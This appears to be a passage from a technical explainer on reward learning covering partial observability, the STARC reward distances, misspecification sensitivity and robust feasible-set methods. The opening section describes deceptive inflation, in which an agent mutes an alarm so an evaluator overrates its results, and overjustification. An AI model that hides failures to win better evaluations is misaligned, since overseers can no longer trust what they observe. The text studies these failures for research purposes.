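People who compare an agent's attempts often can't see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only some observations of each trajectory. The evaluator forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced those observations, computes the expected return under that belief, and chooses between trajectories with Boltzmann probabilities based on these expected returns. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will treat the evaluator's expected returns as the true returns.

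Suppose an alarm normally sounds when "risky" has led to l, and there is a fourth action, "muted", which switches off the alarm. "Muted" leads to h 30% of the time and to l otherwise, so its true expected reward is 3. An evaluator who doesn't know that the alarm is off hears nothing, assumes that the agent reached h, and judges every "muted" clip as worth 10. An agent trained on these comparisons takes "muted" every time and earns 3 on average, although "risky" would have earned 5. The learned reward does not even give the right optimal policy, whereas Boltzmann comparisons by a fully informed evaluator would have determined every reward.

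Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure deceptive inflation. The agent gets a better evaluation by making the evaluator overestimate its performance. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. For example, a cleaning robot might spend time photographing clean rooms instead of cleaning more rooms.

If an agent's policy is best according to the evaluator's beliefs but not truly optimal, the evaluator must overestimate its return more on average than an optimal policy's, underestimate it less, or both. This follows because a policy's average believed return equals its true expected return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and the agent's policy has a lower true return than an optimal policy but at least as high a believed return.

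A learner can avoid some of this harm if it knows what the evaluator sees and believes. In the example, comparisons involving "risky" reveal that h is worth 10 and l is worth 0, because the alarm distinguishes them. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the learner can apply these values to "muted" and correctly calculate that it is worth 3.

But if the reward can also depend on the action, the learner has no evidence about the reward for reaching l by "muted", because the evaluator never believes this has happened and so that reward never affects their choices. A reward of 0 makes "muted" worth 3, while a reward of 100 makes it worth 73, and both fit the data perfectly. Lang and colleagues show that, with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback sometimes determines the return function up to a constant, but sometimes leaves an ambiguity that more feedback of the same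 kind cannot remove.

The evaluator's beliefs matter as much as what they see. If they knew that "muted" switched off the alarm and led to h 30% of the time, they would judge each silent clip as worth 3 without finding out how it ended. The learner would then order the policies correctly in this environment, but the judgments would not show how much of that 3 came from h and how much from l.

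## What do finite data and approximate answers leave uncertain?

A learner with finite data almost never gets the reward exactly right, even if its model of people is correct. In the four-outcome example, it might estimate the expected rewards of "risky", "safe" and "wait" as 5, 3.9 and 1 instead of 5, 4 and 1. Strictly speaking, these estimates give the wrong policy order, but they do far less harm than estimates of 1, 4 and 5. We need a distance between reward functions to tell such cases apart.

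Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't give a useful distance between them. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change the policy order. Multiplying the same rewards by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions with nearly equal numbers but opposite policy orders.

### Three steps to a distance

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid both problems. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

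1. Remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and replace the reward of each transition with E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s). This is the advantage of a under π, which stays the same under exactly these two kinds of change.
2. Remove the scale. Treat the result as one long list of numbers and divide it by its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. A list of zeros stays as it is.
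3. Measure the distance between the two standardised lists. We halve it here, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

Under the true R, the uniformly random policy earns 3.33 on average, so the advantages of the three actions are 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. The length of this list is 2.94, and dividing by it gives 0.57, 0.23 and −0.79. All advantages in the terminal states are zero. (The full list repeats each number for every possible next state, but the repetition cancels in the second step.)

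| Reward function | Expected rewards | Standardised | Distance from R | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.57, 0.23, −0.79 | 0 | 0% |
| Rival 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.79, −0.23, −0.57 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Rival 3 | 3, 4, 1 | 0.15, 0.62, −0.77 | 0.28 | 50% |
| −R | −5, −4, −1 | −0.57, −0.23, 0.79 | 1 | 100% |

The distance between two reward functions is zero if and only if they rank policies in the same order, because the first two steps remove exactly the differences that don't affect that order.

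The last column shows the most true return we could lose by switching to a policy that the other reward function ranks at least as high, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. We could lose half of that gap under both Rival 2, which has the right optimal policy, and Rival 3, which doesn't. Under Rival 2, "safe" ties with a policy that takes "risky" a quarter of the time and otherwise waits, but their true returns are 4 and 2. Under Rival 3, "risky" ties with a policy that takes "safe" two thirds of the time and otherwise waits, but their true returns are 5 and 3. The distance is therefore too strict for someone who only cares about the optimal policy.

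### Why the distance bounds regret

Regret is the return lost by using one policy instead of another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two reward functions.

Suppose every policy's returns J₁ and J₂ under the standardised versions of R₁ and R₂ differ by at most u. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + u ≤ J₂(π₂) + u ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2u, so switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers J₁ by at most 2u. Since u is small when the distance between R₁ and R₂ is small, undoing the standardisation gives the bound.

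A lower bound of the same form also holds. Expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts, so if R₁ and R₂ point in different directions, there are two policies that tie under R₂ but not under R₁. The larger the angle between the directions, the larger the gap between the two policies' returns under R₁ can be. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both the upper and lower bounds differs from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

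However, those constants can be large. Errors in individual rewards can add up over time, so the general argument includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The distance also applies to only one environment. Swapping the rewards for h and l gives a function whose distance from the true R is 0 in the original environment but 0.76 in one where "risky" leads to h nine times out of ten. Someone who plans to use a learned reward in a new environment should therefore calculate the distance there.

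### Do distances predict regret in practice?

Two earlier distances are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, and DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues introduced in 2022. Both try to remove potential shaping from the two rewards being compared, but neither removes S′-redistribution. They then convert the correlation ρ between the resulting rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

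The EPIC distance between two reward functions can be close to zero even when they rank policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose we start with R and −R, and in both we add 1,000 to the reward for reaching h by "risky" and subtract 1,000 from the reward for reaching l by "risky". The two functions now have nearly the same rewards, but they still rank policies in opposite orders because the changes cancel on average. Larger changes bring the EPIC distance as close to zero as we like. EPIC limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, but that size can be huge even when all policies earn similar returns.

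*STARC*, co-written by EPIC's lead author, Adam Gleave, criticizes EPIC for ignoring the environment's dynamics. EPIC does this on purpose. If the EPIC distance between two reward functions is zero, they differ only by shaping and scaling, so they agree in every environment, which a STARC distance of zero doesn't guarantee. *STARC* also criticizes DARD, which uses the dynamics but can still be affected by the rewards of impossible transitions.

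Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and drew 16 pairs of random reward functions in each environment. They then moved from one function in each pair to the other in 16 steps, so the comparisons included both similar and very different functions. They measured regret as the average loss from using each function's optimal policy when the other function was the true reward, as a share of the possible range.

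| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC, original version | 0.778 |
| DARD, original version | 0.782 |
| STARC, same way of measuring length | 0.856 |
| STARC, best version | 0.873 |

The STARC versions did better than EPIC-style versions in 40 of 42 matched comparisons, but some of the advantage depends on how one measures length. The best DARD-style version reached a correlation of 0.861, and the highest correlation, 0.876, came from a method that removes only shaping and gives more weight to likely transitions. The experiment also measured regret only for optimal policies, while the theorems concern the worst pair of policies, so it tests a narrower use than the distance was designed for.

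Larger environments add another source of error because researchers have to estimate the distance between reward functions from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues used a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but an estimate of 0.90 does not show that the true reward and its shaped copy are equivalent.

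### When small modelling errors become large reward errors

With a distance between rewards, we can ask whether a slightly wrong model of people leads to only a slightly wrong reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the exact standard of robustness with a tolerance ε. The learned reward must be within ε of the true one, whether the model is right or wrong.

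The optimal-policy model fails this test even when the demonstrator is optimal. Expected rewards of 5, 4.9 and 0 produce the same optimal behaviour as 5, 0 and 4.9, but the distance between the two reward functions is about 0.85. Here, a learner that assumes optimality can't meet any tolerance much below that, even with perfect data. In nearly every environment, the model fails for all sufficiently small tolerances ε.

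When a Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy (MCE) model of the demonstrator is correct, the inferred reward is close enough to the true one, because these models determine the order of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the models tolerate a demonstrator exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within a distance ε of the true reward.

This does not include everyone who behaves almost as the model predicts. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 and rewards a thousand times smaller than in the example takes the three actions with probabilities 0.3339, 0.3336 and 0.3326. Reversing the sign of every reward changes these to 0.3328, 0.3331 and 0.3341. A tiny error in the observed policy can thus produce a reward at distance 1, the maximum. Wrong models and finite data can both cause such an error, because a policy estimated from a sample is always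 slightly off. In this case, the learner would need more than a million observed choices to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

Skalse and Abate show that the problem affects every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, since S′-redistribution can make the individual rewards large while leaving behaviour unchanged. Knowing that the advantages are neither tiny nor huge would help. If they are tiny, the demonstrator acts almost at random, and if they are huge, the demonstrator almost never makes an informative mistake.

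The same paper also shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct discount doesn't give a nearly correct reward. We saw that rewards of 451 for reaching w and −500 for leaving it fit the demonstrations at a discount of 0.9. If the demonstrator's discount is really 0.89, those rewards are at distance 0.93 from the true reward. If the discount were wrong by only 0.001, rewards about ten times larger would be just as far from the true reward.

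Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount can always cause an error of at least 0.5 if actions affect where the agent goes, and that wrong transition probabilities can do so too. They describe an error of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while a right angle corresponds to an error of 0.71.

These results concern the worst reward function that fits, so a single bad candidate counts as failure. If the learner knew that all rewards in the last example lay between −10 and 10, the wrong discount could cause an error of at most 0.004. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to reward functions that are likely to be true. The guarantee would then hold with high probability rather than for every reward function.

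### Low error on the training data

Developers usually check a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can be misleading. If a given data distribution covers every transition, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

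Suppose "wait" makes up 0.1% of the training data in the four-outcome example, and the learned reward is perfect except that it gives w a reward of 6 instead of 1. The average error is only 0.005. But training on this reward makes the agent always wait, the action that the data almost never covered, so it gets the lowest possible return.

If every transition makes up at least a share q of the data and the average absolute error is e, no reward can be wrong by more than e/q. Returns are wrong by at most e/(q(1 − γ)), and regret is at most twice that. When q is 0.001, the average error must be tiny for this bound to be useful.

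A KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy close to a reference policy, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy waits 0.1% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between "risky" and "safe", and the penalty has weight λ = 1. If the learned reward for waiting is 20, the average error on data from the reference policy is only 0.019, but the trained agent waits more than 99.9% of the time. When the reference policy takes an action a thousand times less often, that action's contribution to the average error falls by a factor of a thousand, but the reward needed to overcome the penalty rises by only about 7λ. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures persist under regularised training in general.

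### Planning for the worst reward that fits

A learner can keep the whole feasible set, meaning every reward function that fits the data, instead of trusting one learned reward. New feedback can only shrink this set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the answer that minimizes the worst-case loss over the set. That worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task.

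Suppose a learner in the four-outcome example knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 10 and that the outcomes rank h, m, w, l from best to worst, with ties allowed. "Risky" could then be better than "safe" by 5 (if h is worth 10 and the rest 0) or worse by 5 (if h and m are worth 10 and l is worth 0). Committing to either action risks a loss of 5. A coin toss between them loses at most 2.5, so it is the best choice for minimizing the worst-case loss.

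Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much better one policy is than another. The possible values form an interval, so the algorithm finds the two ends, returns the midpoint and reports half the width as the largest possible error. In the example, the true difference between "risky" and "safe" is 1, but the interval runs from −5 to 5, so the estimate is 0, give or take 5. If the learner also sees an optimal demonstrator take "risky", the interval shrinks to between 0 and 5 and the estimate becomes 2.5, give or take 2.5.

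Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who assigns values to the objects an agent meets on a three-lane road. From six pieces of feedback, the algorithm found that her preference for one policy over another lay between −0.62 and 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an error of 1.64, the full width of the interval. The width is more useful here than the midpoint, because the interval includes zero and so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

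The approach depends on the feasible set containing the true reward. If Alice made a mistake in one comparison and the learner treated it as certain, the true reward could fall outside the set. The reported maximum error would then no longer be a guaranteed upper limit on the actual error.

### How much data does a learner need?

Rob-ReL's guarantee covers the error from estimating policies and environments with finite data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss exceeds the unavoidable worst-case loss by no more than ε. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the number of trajectories it needs from each demonstrated or compared policy is at most

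|S||A|H⁵ · log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

where H is the number of steps in the task and ξ is a safety margin. Some reward function must satisfy every piece of feedback with at least this margin to spare. For demonstrations, the learner also needs exploratory trajectories from the environment, with log(1/δ) replaced by |S| + log(1/δ).

The margin rules out demonstrators whom the learner assumes to be exactly optimal, because no policy can be better than optimal under any reward function. The learner has to allow a demonstrator to fall short of optimal by at least ξ. The bound also doesn't count preference labels. It treats each comparison as a known fact, and for comparisons of single trajectories it requires no further samples. So a developer can't use the bound to decide whether to pay for more demonstrations or more comparisons.

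To answer that question, we can apply a standard large-sample approximation to the four-outcome example. Suppose the demonstrator and the person making comparisons both follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and we want to estimate how much better "risky" is than "safe" with a standard error of 0.25.

- The demonstrator chooses "risky" and "safe" often, so about 80 observed choices are enough.
- Comparisons of outcomes have to establish how far h is above m and how far m is above l. The person almost always prefers h to m, so this takes about 3,000 comparisons, even if we divide them between the pairs as efficiently as possible.

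Demonstrations need far fewer observations here, although comparisons are less ambiguous. The result could reverse with other rewards or another β, and a person may not be equally reliable at both tasks. One comparison may also take much less effort than one demonstration.

In both cases, halving the error takes four times as much data, as it does in Rob-ReL's bound. The 2026 method by Villin and colleagues has a faster rate, roughly 1/n after n rounds, but that rate is for the trained agent's loss, which can shrink faster than the error in the reward. With an entropy bonus, for example, a small error in the reward moves the agent only slightly away from a smooth maximum, so halving the error cuts the loss in the regularised objective to about a quarter. Rates are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of error and the same kind of data.

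They must also concern a question that both sources can answer. The 3,000 comparisons would show what to do if the chance of reaching h changed, but no number of demonstrations in the original environment would.
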